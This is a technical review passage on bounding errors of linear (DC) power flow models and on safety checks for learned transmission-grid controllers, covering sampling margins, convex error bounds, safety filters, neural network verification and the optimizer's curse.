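This result does not rule out a linear check with a margin, because the check requires only that the true flows stay within limits, not that the DC solution satisfy the AC equations exactly. The proof applies equally to a grid that loses 1 kilowatt and one that loses 100 MW, so it does not show how large the flow error is. Suppose the lines of the triangle lose 3 MW in total and the generator at bus 1 supplies the losses. The planned schedule was infeasible in Baker's sense, but the losses add at most 3 MW to the flow on line 1–3, which stays below 110 MW. A 3 MW margin would have covered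 them.

The result matters more to a program that sends out DC schedules without correcting them. According to a report by the US energy regulator FERC, which Baker cites, many operators compute a DC schedule and then modify it until it satisfies the AC equations. In 5,000 simulated cases on a 14-bus grid, the gap between DC and AC generation widened as load grew, so a margin chosen at low load may be too small at peak load.

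### What random samples allow one to claim

The easiest way to choose $e_\ell$ is to sample. Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 random redispatches, solves each with both models and finds that 99 per cent of the errors are below 4 MW. With a margin of 4 MW, the engineer can then make the statistical claim that about 1 per cent of redispatches drawn in the same way will have a larger error. Fewer will be false acceptances, because a false acceptance also requires the line to be close to its limit.

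If the error exceeds the margin in none of the 10,000 samples, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than 0.03 per cent of such redispatches. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so there could still be up to about 30 errors a year larger than the margin.

The claim also assumes that future actions come from the distribution the engineer sampled, but a learned controller chooses its actions by a different process. The same objection applies to Shamseldein's empirical margin of 10.24 MW. A worst-case bound holds for every action in the region, however rare, including one that a controller has found by exploiting the model's mistakes.

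### Computing the worst DC error

In *Error Bounds on the DC Power Flow Approximation*, Dvijotham and Molzahn (2016) use optimisation to bound the error of the DC approximation. To support their view that no simple rule of thumb will do, they quote Stott and colleagues, who could not "discern any statistical patterns in the dc-flow error scatters". The optimisation uses the same voltage angles in the AC and DC equations. It searches all states within stated limits on voltages, angle differences and injections for the one where the two equations differ most in the power injected at a bus.

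This problem is non-convex, so an ordinary solver can stop at a state where the error is larger than at nearby states but not the largest overall. Dvijotham and Molzahn therefore replace the AC equations with looser convex constraints, which every AC solution satisfies but some impossible states may satisfy too. The maximum error under these constraints is an upper bound on the true worst-case error. An ordinary solver applied to the original problem gives a lower bound.

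In the tests, injections varied by up to 50 per cent around a normal operating point, and angle differences were limited to 30 degrees. The upper and lower bounds on the worst-case error stayed within 6 MW of each other on a 14-bus grid, and within 10 MW over a wide range of variation on grids of 30 and 57 buses. On a 118-bus grid, the gap was below 10 MW only while injections varied by less than 10 per cent, and it grew quickly after that. At each level of variation, 1,000 random sets of injections all produced errors below the upper bound, but deliberately chosen injections could produce much larger errors.

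The result is not yet a margin for a line. A check receives injections and predicts flows, whereas this method receives angles and bounds the error in injections. The two are related. Let $e_i$ be the worst injection error at bus $i$, and let $c_\ell$ be the worst error in the DC flow on line $\ell$ when the model has the true angles. Passing the injection errors through the PTDF matrix gives

$$|f_\ell-\hat f_\ell|\le c_\ell+\sum_i|H_{\ell,i}|\,e_i$$

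The sum assumes that every bus reaches its worst error at the same moment and in the most harmful direction. This may be impossible, so the margin could be far too large to use. Fixing the injections and maximising the flow error directly would give a tighter margin. Dvijotham and Molzahn did not do this because the optimiser might then return a low-voltage AC solution at which nobody would run the grid.

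The inequality also applies to a full DC solution. A check that adds DC changes to measured flows has an error equal to the difference between the DC errors before and after the action. That difference is usually small, but in the worst case it is twice the bound.

Computing the upper bounds on a quad-core computer took about one minute for a 14-bus grid and 75 minutes for a 118-bus grid. Dvijotham and Molzahn propose running the calculation every few hours and solving the separate problems in parallel. This schedule suits redispatch, but each result covers only one arrangement of the grid. Repeating the calculation for the loss of each of the 118-bus grid's 186 lines would take nearly ten days on the same computer, and every switching action would need its own calculation.

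*Synchronized states of power grids and oscillator networks by convex optimization* bounds the error in each line's flow directly, for given injections. In the notation used for outage factors, this 2024 paper proves that

$$|f_\ell-\hat f_\ell|\le\sqrt{K_\ell\,(1-\varphi_{\ell\ell})}\;r$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most power the line could carry at its present voltages, $\varphi_{\ell\ell}$ is the share of a transfer between the line's two ends that uses the line itself, and $r$ is a single number for the whole grid in a given state. On a bridge, $\varphi_{\ell\ell}=1$ and the bound is zero, as it should be, because the power balance alone fixes the flow there. A comparison with a million random sets of injections on a 30-bus grid suggests that the grid-wide bound behind this formula is tight. However, the formula covers only active power in a grid without losses, so it bounds the error from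 the sine approximation and leaves out errors from resistance and changing voltage.

### Linear models that err on one side

Since only an underestimated loading can lead to a false acceptance, Buason, Molzahn and Misra (2022), in *A Sample-Based Approach for Computing Conservative Linear Power Flow Approximations*, fit linear models that lean the other way. They draw random loads, solve the AC equations for each set, and look for the linear function $g$ of the injections that comes closest to the results without falling below any of them. For a quantity $y$ with sampled values $y_m$ at injections $u_m$, the fit is

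$$\min_g\sum_m|y_m-g(u_m)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(u_m)\ge y_m\text{ for every }m$$

A standard linear programming solver can solve this. Reversing the inequality gives an underestimate, which a check needs for a lower voltage limit. The margin is part of the model, so the check compares $g$ directly with the limit. The gap between $g$ and the true value can also vary with the state, whereas a constant margin has to be wide enough for every state.

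The inequality holds for the samples, and a new state may still fall on the wrong side. To reduce such violations, Buason and colleagues draw another 10,000 samples, add those that break the inequality to the fit, and repeat. For the voltage at one bus of a 300-bus grid, twelve rounds lowered the share of violations from 7.39 to 0.92 per cent. They then use a general inequality for random samples,

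$$\Pr(\mu>\hat\mu+\delta)\le e^{-2\delta^2M}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the share of violations among $M$ fresh samples and $\mu$ is the true share. With 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 1.2 percentage points, so the true share on the 300-bus grid is below 2.1 per cent. An exact binomial calculation lowers this to about 1.1 per cent. Either figure is a confidence statement about random loads, so the method belongs with sampled percentiles, although the word "conservative" may suggest a proof.

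Fitting a linear model to err in one direction can make it less accurate. On a 6-bus grid, an ordinary linearisation around one operating point had an average voltage error of 0.018 per unit, while the linear underestimate had an error of 0.032. Fitting the square of the voltage instead lowered the underestimate's error to 0.013. On the 300-bus grid, all the one-sided fits were more accurate than the ordinary linearisation because they used samples from the whole operating range.

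All these tests concern voltage. Buason and colleagues say the procedure also works for line flows but do not test it on them. They also discard samples for which the AC solver finds no solution, so a fitted model will return a normal-looking voltage for injections that the grid cannot supply. The same three researchers have since published *Sample-Based Conservative Bias Linear Power Flow Approximations* (2024), which balances accuracy against one-sidedness, and *Sample-Based Piecewise Linear Power Flow Approximations Using Second-Order Sensitivities* (2025), which joins several linear pieces to follow the curvature.

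In grids without loops, some linear models can be proved to err in only one direction. *Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow, Part I* (2014) shows that dropping the loss terms from such a grid's equations gives one linear model that always underestimates the power flowing to the loads and another that always overestimates branch flows. Most distribution grids run without loops, but transmission grids have them.

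### Regions where a safe AC solution exists

Instead of bounding the error of a linear model, Lee, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets*, describe a set of injections for which the AC equations certainly have a solution within limits. A single line shows how the proof works. The line has no losses and nominal voltage at both ends, and its angle difference $\delta$ must stay within 30 degrees. With $p$ for the power multiplied by the reactance, the AC equation is $p=\sin\delta$, which can also be written as

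$$\delta=p+(\delta-\sin\delta)$$

If $\delta$ lies between $-b$ and $b$, the bracket is at most $b-\sin b$ in size, so the right-hand side also lies between $-b$ and $b$ whenever $|p|\le\sin b$. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that maps such an interval into itself has at least one fixed point, and that point solves the equation. With $b$ at 30 degrees, we can therefore certify every $p$ up to 0.5, which is the true limit. A DC check with the same angle limit would accept $p$ up to 0.524, where the real angle is 31.6 degrees.

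For a whole grid, the interval becomes a box of angle differences and load voltages. Lee and colleagues rewrite the AC equations as a Newton step whose Jacobian stays fixed at a known safe operating point. They bound each product, sine and cosine above and below with simple quadratic functions, then derive conditions under which the step maps the box into itself. If the box also lies within the voltage, angle and reactive limits, so does the solution. The conditions are convex and quadratic, and their number grows linearly with the number of buses and lines. Testing one redispatch requires finding a suitable box, which takes more computation than a matrix multiplication.

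The certified set is convex, so if it contains both the present injections and a proposed redispatch, it contains every point on the straight line between them. An operator who ramps the generators along that line therefore has a safe steady state at each point. The proof does not show that the generators will settle into those states, and a second, unsafe solution may exist outside the box.

It is less clear how much of the safe region the method rejects. Lee and colleagues plot two-dimensional slices of the certified set for grids of 9 to 118 buses, changing two injections and holding the rest fixed. The certified set reaches the true limit along some edges and stops short along others. These slices give little idea of the method's coverage when dozens of generators move together. The published conditions restrict angle differences instead of line currents, so a thermal check would need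 an extra constraint.

Switching is harder to certify because the method needs a safe operating point in the new arrangement. The program has to solve the AC power flow after the switch to find one, and that solution already shows whether the switch is safe, which is what the check was meant to determine. The certified set then adds only how far injections could drift before the new arrangement became unsafe.

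### A safety filter for frequency control

A grid can be within every limit and still leave the controller with no safe action. For example, frequency may be just above its lower limit but falling too fast for the available batteries to stop it. A check that looks only one step ahead would accept the action that led to this state. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, prevent this by keeping the grid inside a smaller set of states from which the controller can always stay safe.

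Their model describes how generator angles and frequencies change from one time step to the next:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Ed_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the change in output ordered from batteries and other inverter-based equipment, and $d_t$ is a disturbance, such as a change in load, that can take any value in a bounded set $D$. Before training, an optimisation program finds a polytope $S$ (a region with flat sides) inside the operating limits, and a linear controller $u=Kx$ that keeps the state in $S$ under every disturbance in $D$. An action is safe if the next state stays in $S$ for every disturbance in $D$. Because the model and the constraints are linear, the safe actions at each moment also form a polytope.

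The filter converts every output of the neural network into a safe action, so it never needs to reject one. The network produces numbers between −1 and 1, and a formula scales them to fit the current safe set, with 0 corresponding to the linear controller's action. Suppose a battery can safely change its power by −2 to +6 MW, and the linear controller would choose +1 MW. Relative to that choice, the safe range is −3 to +5 MW. A network output of 0.5 becomes half of 5, or 2.5 MW, which is added to the linear controller's +1 MW to give an order of +3.5 MW. An output of −1 gives an order of −2 MW, the lower safe limit.

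With several batteries, the stretching factor comes from the largest of the simple ratios calculated for each side of the polytope, so the program need not solve an optimisation problem at every step. The network can still reach every safe action. The formula is also differentiable almost everywhere, so the network can learn with the filter in place.

Tabas and Zhang tested the filter on a 9-bus grid with a limit of 0.1 radians on generator angles. The filtered controller stayed within the limit throughout training and testing and had a lower cost than the linear controller. A second network, trained with a penalty for violations instead of a filter, exceeded the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then exceeded it again in testing.

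The proof applies to the linear model, whose coefficients come from DC power flow. The simulation appears to use the same model, so it does not test the filter under nonlinear dynamics. Tabas and Zhang note that $D$ can include modelling errors as extra disturbances at each bus, but this requires a bound on those errors. A larger $D$ shrinks $S$, and if $D$ is too large, no suitable $S$ exists. Losing a line changes the matrix $A$, and Tabas and Zhang leave such topology changes to future work.

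### Proofs about the neural network itself

A runtime check tests each proposal as it arrives. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) instead look for the worst proposal a neural network could make for any input in a given region. Their networks receive the demand at each bus and predict the cheapest generator outputs under the DC model. Within the region, each load can vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum.

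The method relies on each neuron computing a weighted sum and outputting it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once every neuron's on-or-off state is fixed, the network is a linear function. Venzke and colleagues therefore represent each state with a variable that is 0 or 1. They calculate line flows with the PTDF matrix and maximise the overload with a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear problems with such variables. If the solver finishes, it has accounted for every combination of neuron states that the constraints allow.

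They compared these results with the largest overload among 100,000 sampled inputs. The figures are averages over five networks for each grid.

| Buses | Largest line overload in the samples (MW) | Largest found by optimisation (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 39 | 37.2 | 120.0 | 3.2 |
| 57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 118 | 15.6 | 510.8 | 32.7 |
| 162 | 180.0 | 974.1 | 5.4 |
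| 300 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 | 5.0 |

On the 118-bus grid, sampling 100,000 random inputs missed almost all of the possible overload. The worst inputs lay at the edges of the region, where many loads take extreme values together, and random sampling rarely produces such combinations. For the 57-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues report a certificate that no input in the region overloads a line.

That certificate is weaker because, to save time, any neuron that was always on or always off across the samples is fixed in that state. An unsampled input could switch such a neuron, and the solver would then exclude that input. A strict proof would have to show that no fixed neuron can switch anywhere in the region. The large overloads in the table are real, since each comes from an actual input to the network, but the true worst case could be larger.

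The calculation took about five minutes on a laptop for each neural network with 150 hidden neurons. Finding how far the predicted outputs can be from the optimal ones was harder. It took 26 minutes on the 118-bus system, and the solver did not finish within three hours on the 162-bus or 300-bus system. If the solver finishes, the answer is exact for the inputs it covers, so the method itself adds no conservatism. But it treats every combination of loads in the region as possible, including some that may never occur.

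An operator can use such a proof before deployment to learn how much work the runtime check will have to do. If no input can cause an overload, the check is redundant within the region. If some inputs can, the solver returns examples that engineers can use for retraining. Venzke and colleagues found that training on a wider range of loads than the network would receive in use greatly reduced the worst case. When they narrowed the tested range by 8 percentage points at each end, the worst-case figures on three grids fell below a fifth of their original values.

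The runtime check is still needed when loads leave the region the proof covers or a line goes out of service. The proof uses the same DC model as the check, so both would miss the same AC overload. Lowering each line's limit by a proven error bound $e_\ell$ before running the solver would extend the result to AC flows. Each action a switching controller can choose has its own PTDF matrix, so the solver would have to take the actions one at a time and search only the inputs for which the controller chooses that action. At five minutes each, the 203 actions that Zetto and colleagues keep on the 14-bus grid would take about 17 hours.

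## Why errors on a learned controller's proposals can exceed errors on random actions

A test on random actions measures how often a linear check would fail for a controller that acted at random. A learned controller favours certain actions in certain grid states, so the check's error rate in service depends on how often it fails on those. Suppose a controller has 200 available actions and the DC model wrongly passes two of them. A test that tries all 200 equally often finds an error rate of 1 per cent. If the trained controller uses only ten actions, each equally often, the error rate is 10 per cent when the ten include one of the wrongly passed actions and zero when they include neither.

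Trained controllers use few of their available actions. Subramanian and colleagues' controller relied mainly on two of the seven substations it could switch, and one or two changes were enough in most scenarios. Van der Sar and colleagues report that several versions of a controller for a 14-bus grid under attack used 8 to 13 different actions on average. An error on one favoured action therefore recurs, but barely affects an average over all available actions. Using few actions can raise or lower the check's error rate, but there are several reasons to expect a higher rate.

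### Acting when lines are near their limits

Designers often let a learned controller act only when the grid is under stress. In *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading*, Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues (2021) tested controllers that acted only when at least one line carried more than 80 per cent of its limit. Marchesini and colleagues offer a rule that keeps the controller idle below 95 per cent. If a test drew grid states from a whole year, such controllers would do nothing in most of them.

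A prediction error is more likely to change the check's result when a line is near its limit. Suppose the errors in the predicted loading ratio are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, and the check has no margin. An action that leaves a line at a true ratio of 1.05 passes only if the prediction is at least 0.05 too low, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time. At a true ratio of 1.01, the action passes 31 per cent of the time. At 0.90, no error can cause a false acceptance, because the line is within its limit. The DC model's errors also tend to grow with loading, so the standard deviation may be larger when the controller acts.

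Random actions can also be too harmful to test a check properly. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026), a program that chose random actions on a 14-bus grid lasted 1.6 five-minute steps on average, while the trained controller lasted all 2,017. Many of the random actions were probably so harmful that even a check using a crude model would have rejected them. A check could catch nearly all of these and still miss many actions that cause small overloads, which a trained controller is more likely to propose.

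Optimised redispatch also tends to reach operating limits, because the cheapest schedule usually uses some lines or generators fully. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (2026) calculates the smallest adjustment that makes such schedules satisfy the AC equations. For DC schedules, the adjustment involved generators with 15.6 per cent of total capacity on average and raised the cost by 1.1 per cent. Even schedules from an AC optimisation needed adjustments to generators with 6.1 per cent of capacity if the solver stopped at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-8}$. A controller trained to imitate DC schedules would probably produce schedules that need correction too.

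### Choosing the lowest prediction among many

Suppose a controller predicts the highest loading ratio after each of 100 candidate actions and proposes the action with the lowest prediction. All 100 would really leave the grid equally loaded, and the prediction errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 per cent of the rating. The predictions then differ only in their errors, so the controller always proposes the action whose loading the model understates most. With $n$ candidates, the average understatement is

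$$\sigma\,n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For 100 candidates, this is $2.51\,\sigma$, or 5 per cent of the rating.

| Candidates | Average understatement in standard deviations | Share of the rating if $\sigma$ is 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7% |
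| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% |

A 5 per cent margin gives little protection here. If every candidate's true loading is just above the limit, a candidate picked at random has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing the check, while the candidate with the lowest predicted loading has a 46 per cent chance.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this as a general problem in decision-making. Somebody who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is correct on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that requires neither normal nor independent errors. Let $t_i$ be the true loading after action $i$ and $p_i$ the predicted loading. If action $a$ has the lowest prediction and action $b$ has the lowest true loading, then

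$$t_a-p_a\;\ge\;t_b-p_a\;\ge\;t_b-p_b$$

because $t_a\ge t_b$ and $p_a\le p_b$. If each action's error averages zero, so does the right-hand side, and the understatement on the left cannot average less than zero.

The 5 per cent figure assumes independent errors and equally good candidates, and relaxing either assumption reduces it. An error that all candidates share doesn't affect their ranking. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the average understatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, which reduces it to 3.5 per cent of the rating at $r=0.5$ and 1.6 per cent at $r=0.9$. High correlations are plausible because all the predictions start from the same measurements and line data. However, the shared error remains and can make all 100 predictions too low.

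If the candidates really differ, the ranking partly reflects those differences. Let the true loadings be normally distributed across the candidates with standard deviation $\tau$. The average understatement of the chosen action is then

$$\frac{2.51\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 2 per cent of the rating, this gives 3.5 per cent if $\tau$ is also 2 per cent and 1.6 per cent if $\tau$ is 6 per cent. With the wider spread, the chosen action's true loading is 14 per cent of the rating below the candidates' average, so choosing the lowest prediction reduces the loading by far more than the error it introduces. The selection effect is most dangerous when all the actions are about equally poor.

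The effect fades more slowly with wider spacing between options than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the corrected figure is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

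A runtime shield can create a selection effect even if the controller never uses the linear model. If the shield responds to each rejection by testing the controller's next choice, it continues until a proposal passes. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the check has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each one. The chance that it passes an unsafe action within ten attempts is then about 40 per cent.

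### Training on the model that checks

A controller can also learn the linear model's mistakes. If designers train it by reinforcement learning on a DC model, an action that overloads a line only in the AC equations gets the same reward as a safe one. Over many training steps, the controller may learn to choose actions whose overloads the DC model misses. A check based on the same model will accept them, because it repeats the calculation that produced the reward. Consistent errors are the most likely to matter. If the model always understates the flow after a particular substation split, the controller has many chances to learn that the split increases its reward.

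Fast DC solvers make it practical to train controllers on a DC model. Westerbeck and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the methods that could use a solver like theirs to evaluate a proposed arrangement. There appears to be no published test of a controller trained on a DC model and then run on AC power flow, so the size of the effect is unknown. Controllers trained in Grid2Op are less exposed to it because the simulator computes AC flows, so an overload that a DC model would miss reduces their reward.

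Dogoulis and Cordy's controller also uses one model's predictions twice, but its model is a neural network. They train the network on simulated outcomes to predict the highest loading ratio after each action, then freeze it. On a 36-substation grid, the controller keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predicted ratios from a library of 66,978, then uses the same predictions to weight the final choice. If all the actions were allowed and equally risky, with independent errors, the predictions for the 512 would be too low by 2.8 standard deviations on average. Real differences between actions must make the effect smaller, but Dogoulis and Cordy do not report the network's error on the actions it selects. The controller still earned 94.6 per cent of the reward of a program that simulated every candidate, so any such errors did limited damage in that test.

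### Switching combinations that operators have not used

Operators know a grid best in its usual arrangement, with most lines and busbars connected. Westerbeck and colleagues (2026) warn that combining many switching actions can move the grid into "less secure de-meshed states". On one of their two European test grids, no single split or line opening relieved the overloads. The simplest plans that worked combined two splits, or one split with two line openings. A search program can find such combinations even if no operator has tried them.

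A linear check may be less accurate in an unfamiliar grid arrangement because nobody has compared its predictions there with measurements. A wrongly recorded switch or line rating can go unnoticed until a plan depends on it. Engineers may not have studied the arrangement's stability either. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* limits how many lines its program may open because engineers typically check dynamic stability in advance only for the usual arrangement and some close variants.

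It is reasonable to infer that errors grow with unfamiliarity, but the available figures are not enough to test this. Westerbeck and colleagues report how many plans passed AC validation for each number of splits and line openings, but not how many were tested, so we cannot tell whether complicated plans failed more often.

### Drift over a run of small changes

A series of small changes can take the grid far from the state at which a program calculated its sensitivities. In the earlier example, a lossless line with nominal voltage at the sending end supplies a load that draws no reactive power. A controller now increases battery charging at the far end in steps of 5 per cent of the most power the line can deliver. The load starts at 30 per cent of that maximum, where the voltage is 0.988 of nominal, and the check must keep the voltage above 0.95. The first step lowers the voltage by about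 0.004, and each later step lowers it by more.

| What the check updates after each step | Steps accepted | True voltage after the last accepted step |
|---|---|---|
| Measured voltage and sensitivity | 5 | 0.958 |
| Measured voltage only | 6 | 0.949 |
| Neither; it adds up predicted changes | 9 | 0.911 |

Without any updates, the check accepts four unsafe steps and still predicts a voltage of 0.953 after the last one. Measuring the voltage again after each step reduces the false acceptances to one, even with an old sensitivity.

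These figures come from a calculation, not from tests of a learned controller. DC factors go out of date only when a switch operates. Van der Sar and colleagues report on controllers that reached a maximum topology depth of 3.2 to 4.4 on average. Topology depth measures how far the grid has moved from its starting arrangement. A check that kept its original PTDF matrix throughout such a run would test later proposals against an outdated grid arrangement.

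### Evidence from grid studies

The most direct evidence comes from Westerbeck and colleagues' study of two European transmission grids. On the smaller grid, with 872 branches, their program used a DC model to evaluate 512,128 arrangements in three minutes. Only 16.9 per cent of the candidates it sent for AC validation passed. About a quarter failed because the total overload had not fallen or the number of overloaded branches had risen, although the DC model had predicted an improvement in both. Many others failed because the AC calculation did not converge, which Westerbeck and colleagues suspect was often a sign of voltage collapse.

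These results show that a search guided by a DC model can produce mostly unacceptable plans. They do not show how much of the failure rate comes from selection, because there was no comparison group of random plans, which might have failed just as often. The search also used random mutation instead of a learned controller and covered a single time step of one historical day. A direct test would record a trained controller's proposals, draw random actions in the same grid states, and compare the DC model's errors on the two groups, using AC power flow as the reference.

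Studies of failing controllers suggest that prediction errors on the few lines a controller overloads matter far more than the average error over all lines. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues examined overloads in 150 simulated weeks on a 14-bus grid, with the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines turned off. Their best controller overloaded only two of the 20 lines. A controller trained without gradually increasing difficulty overloaded four, and on one of them about a quarter of the overloads lasted at least eight consecutive steps, whereas the simulator normally disconnects a line after three.

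Controllers may also make more unsafe proposals on an unfamiliar grid. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) moved storage controllers between distribution grids of 34 and 69 buses. Performance dropped substantially in both directions, and voltage violations were more common than after switching changes within the original grid. The study did not include a linear check, but any check has more chances to accept an unsafe action when the controller proposes more of them.

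Grid studies have documented that controllers act near limits and concentrate on a few actions, and that many plans chosen with a DC model fail in an AC model. The selection effect is a mathematical result, but nobody appears to have measured its size in a learned controller. The effects of training and checking on the same model, of unfamiliar combinations, and of drift are still inferences.

### Remedies and their costs

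Refreshing the sensitivities before each decision removes accumulated drift. For AC sensitivities, each refresh requires a new state estimate and matrix factorisation. Even with fresh sensitivities, a controller can still choose the action with the most favourable error.

Rechecking the best few candidates with an AC power flow catches such errors if the AC model and its data are right, but it takes time. Westerbeck and colleagues allow five minutes for AC validation within a 15-minute run. To save some time, they test the 20 outages that look worst in the DC model before running the full list. If each candidate had an independent 16.9 per cent chance of passing, the program would need 13 rechecks for a 90 per cent chance of finding an acceptable one. Similar candidates tend to fail together, so the real number could be higher. An AC recheck also cannot recover a good action that the linear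 model has already discarded.

The program in *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* ranks line openings with a neural network, then tests the most promising ones with a conventional AC solver. Within 50 seconds, it found five line openings that cut generation costs by 32 per cent on a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid with added data-centre load. Fifty seconds is short enough for a controller that acts every five minutes but too long for one that acts every second.

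Limiting the step size works best for redispatch. The error of a fresh linearisation grows roughly with the square of the step, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. The controller then needs twice as many steps to clear an overload, which leaves the line overloaded for longer. A switching action cannot be divided, but designers can limit how many switching changes are in effect at once, or return the grid to its original arrangement once the stress has passed. Marchesini and colleagues tested such a return rule with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On a 36-substation grid, the controller kept the grid running for 29 per cent of a month with the return rule, compared with 17 per cent under the idle rule alone. On a 14-substation grid, the return rule reduced this slightly, from 99 to 97 per cent. The return rule also requires more switching, which increases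 wear on the breakers.

To calibrate the margin on proposed actions, an engineer runs the controller in simulation and records every proposal, including those the check rejects. The engineer then calculates the understatement for each one with an AC power flow and sets the margin to cover a chosen share of them. In the example with 100 equal candidates, a margin of 4.7 per cent covers 99 per cent of errors on random actions, but selected actions need a margin of 7.4 per cent for the same coverage. The larger margin causes more false rejections. If the margin fails on none of 300 independent proposals, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Proposals from consecutive steps are often alike, so a reliable estimate requires many separate runs. Retraining the controller changes its proposals, so the engineer must then recalibrate the margin.

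Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the decision-maker's prior expectation before choosing. If the candidates' true loadings vary as much as the prediction errors do, the corrected estimate lies halfway between a candidate's prediction and the average for all candidates. This removes the bias if the assumed distributions are right, but Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from. For a grid controller, they could be estimated from AC results for a large sample of candidates, though this would require more computation before deployment.

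Designers can also train the controller on one model and check it with another. Training on AC power flow penalises overloads that a DC check would miss, but each training step takes longer. Designers who need the speed of DC training could instead check with AC power flow or voltage-sensitive factors, but each check would be slower. Either way, someone has to maintain two models and investigate their disagreements. If both models take line data and switch positions from the same database, they will share any mistakes in it.

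## Simulations of learned transmission controllers behind a check

Several research groups have run learned controllers with safeguards on simulated transmission grids. Shamseldein uses a linear model to block actions. Other studies test actions with an AC simulator, penalise violations during training, or use linear factors to choose which actions a controller tries while it learns. A good check is only one possible explanation for a low rejection rate or a long survival time in these studies.

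### A PTDF check on generator control

Shamseldein's controller performs secondary frequency control. After a disturbance, it adjusts generators so that the frequency and the power exchanged between areas return to schedule. The controller is a Decision Transformer, a neural network of the type used in language models, which learns to continue recorded sequences of states, actions and scores. In use, it receives a target score higher than those in the recordings and outputs the next action. The recordings came from 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller, with random noise added to its actions so that the data included good and bad decisions.

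The test grid is a 140-bus model of the power system in north-eastern North America. Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest of its 48 generators with wind turbine models, which reduced the grid's inertia constant from 5.2 to 3.1 seconds. Inertia is the energy stored in rotating machines, and a grid with less of it changes frequency faster. Each proposal had to pass the PTDF screen and then the one-machine frequency model, with automatic generation control as the fallback.

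In 22 runs of 40 seconds each, the two stages rejected 0.78 per cent of proposals, or about 69 of 8,800. The rejections came from the frequency model, which predicted that frequency would change too fast. Shamseldein's table gives a rejection rate of zero for the PTDF screen and his text gives less than 1 per cent, so the runs provide almost no evidence that the screen can catch an overload. There may have been few overloads to catch, because he describes the rejected proposals as large changes of more than 6 MW, and the lines' emergency ratings are 600 to 1,400 MW.

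An earlier version of the network produced absolute targets for each generator instead of changes. These targets required jumps of more than a gigawatt, and the PTDF screen rejected every proposal, so the conventional controller ran the grid the whole time. This shows that the screen can block gross errors, but it is little evidence of how the screen handles actions that put a line slightly over its limit. Shamseldein then had the network produce changes, smoothed them, and penalised large ones in training, after which the PTDF rejections disappeared.

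The final controller reduced the accumulated area control error, a measure of departure from scheduled exchange and frequency, by more than 99 per cent. However, the conventional controller's average was only 0.26 megawatt-seconds, equivalent to an error of 6.5 kilowatts throughout a 40-second run. Shamseldein acknowledges that the percentage could mislead. The simulation forces generation to match demand at every step, so both controllers had the same lowest frequency, 59.407 Hz. His performance table omits counts of line overloads and voltage violations, which the first stage is meant to prevent.

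### How far the error study supports the check

To justify the screen, Shamseldein compared its predicted flows with an AC power flow for redispatches of five sizes.

| Redispatch (MW) | Average error (MW) | Largest error on any line (MW) | Largest error as a multiple of the 10 MW case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.14 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 2.05 | 17 |
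| 300 | 0.34 | 3.33 | 28 |

These errors are small compared with the line ratings, but they unexpectedly grow almost in proportion to the redispatch. The last redispatch is 30 times the first, and its largest error is 28 times as large. If the factors were exact sensitivities at the present operating point, the error would come from curvature and grow roughly with the square of the redispatch, making the last error about 900 times the first. The proportional growth suggests that the factors themselves are slightly off, possibly because they leave out losses or come from a different operating point than the AC calculation. Shamseldein says he computes them from the Jacobian, but he also refers to their implicit DC assumptions.

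In a separate test of 200 random redispatches, the largest error on any line exceeded 6.64 MW in 5 per cent of cases. That is twice the "worst-case" error of 3.33 MW in the table, so the table does not give the worst case for redispatches in general, unless the random ones were larger than 300 MW. Shamseldein does not explain how he got from 6.64 MW to his recommended margin of 10.24 MW. His printed algorithm omits this margin, although it would take up less than 2 per cent of the rating of any monitored line.

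Even if none of the 200 samples had an error above the 10.24 MW margin, an engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such errors affect fewer than 1.5 per cent of random redispatches. At ten actions a second, this allows up to about 540 such errors an hour, though each would cause a false acceptance only if the line were close to its limit. None of the samples came from the controller, so they also leave out any selection effect.

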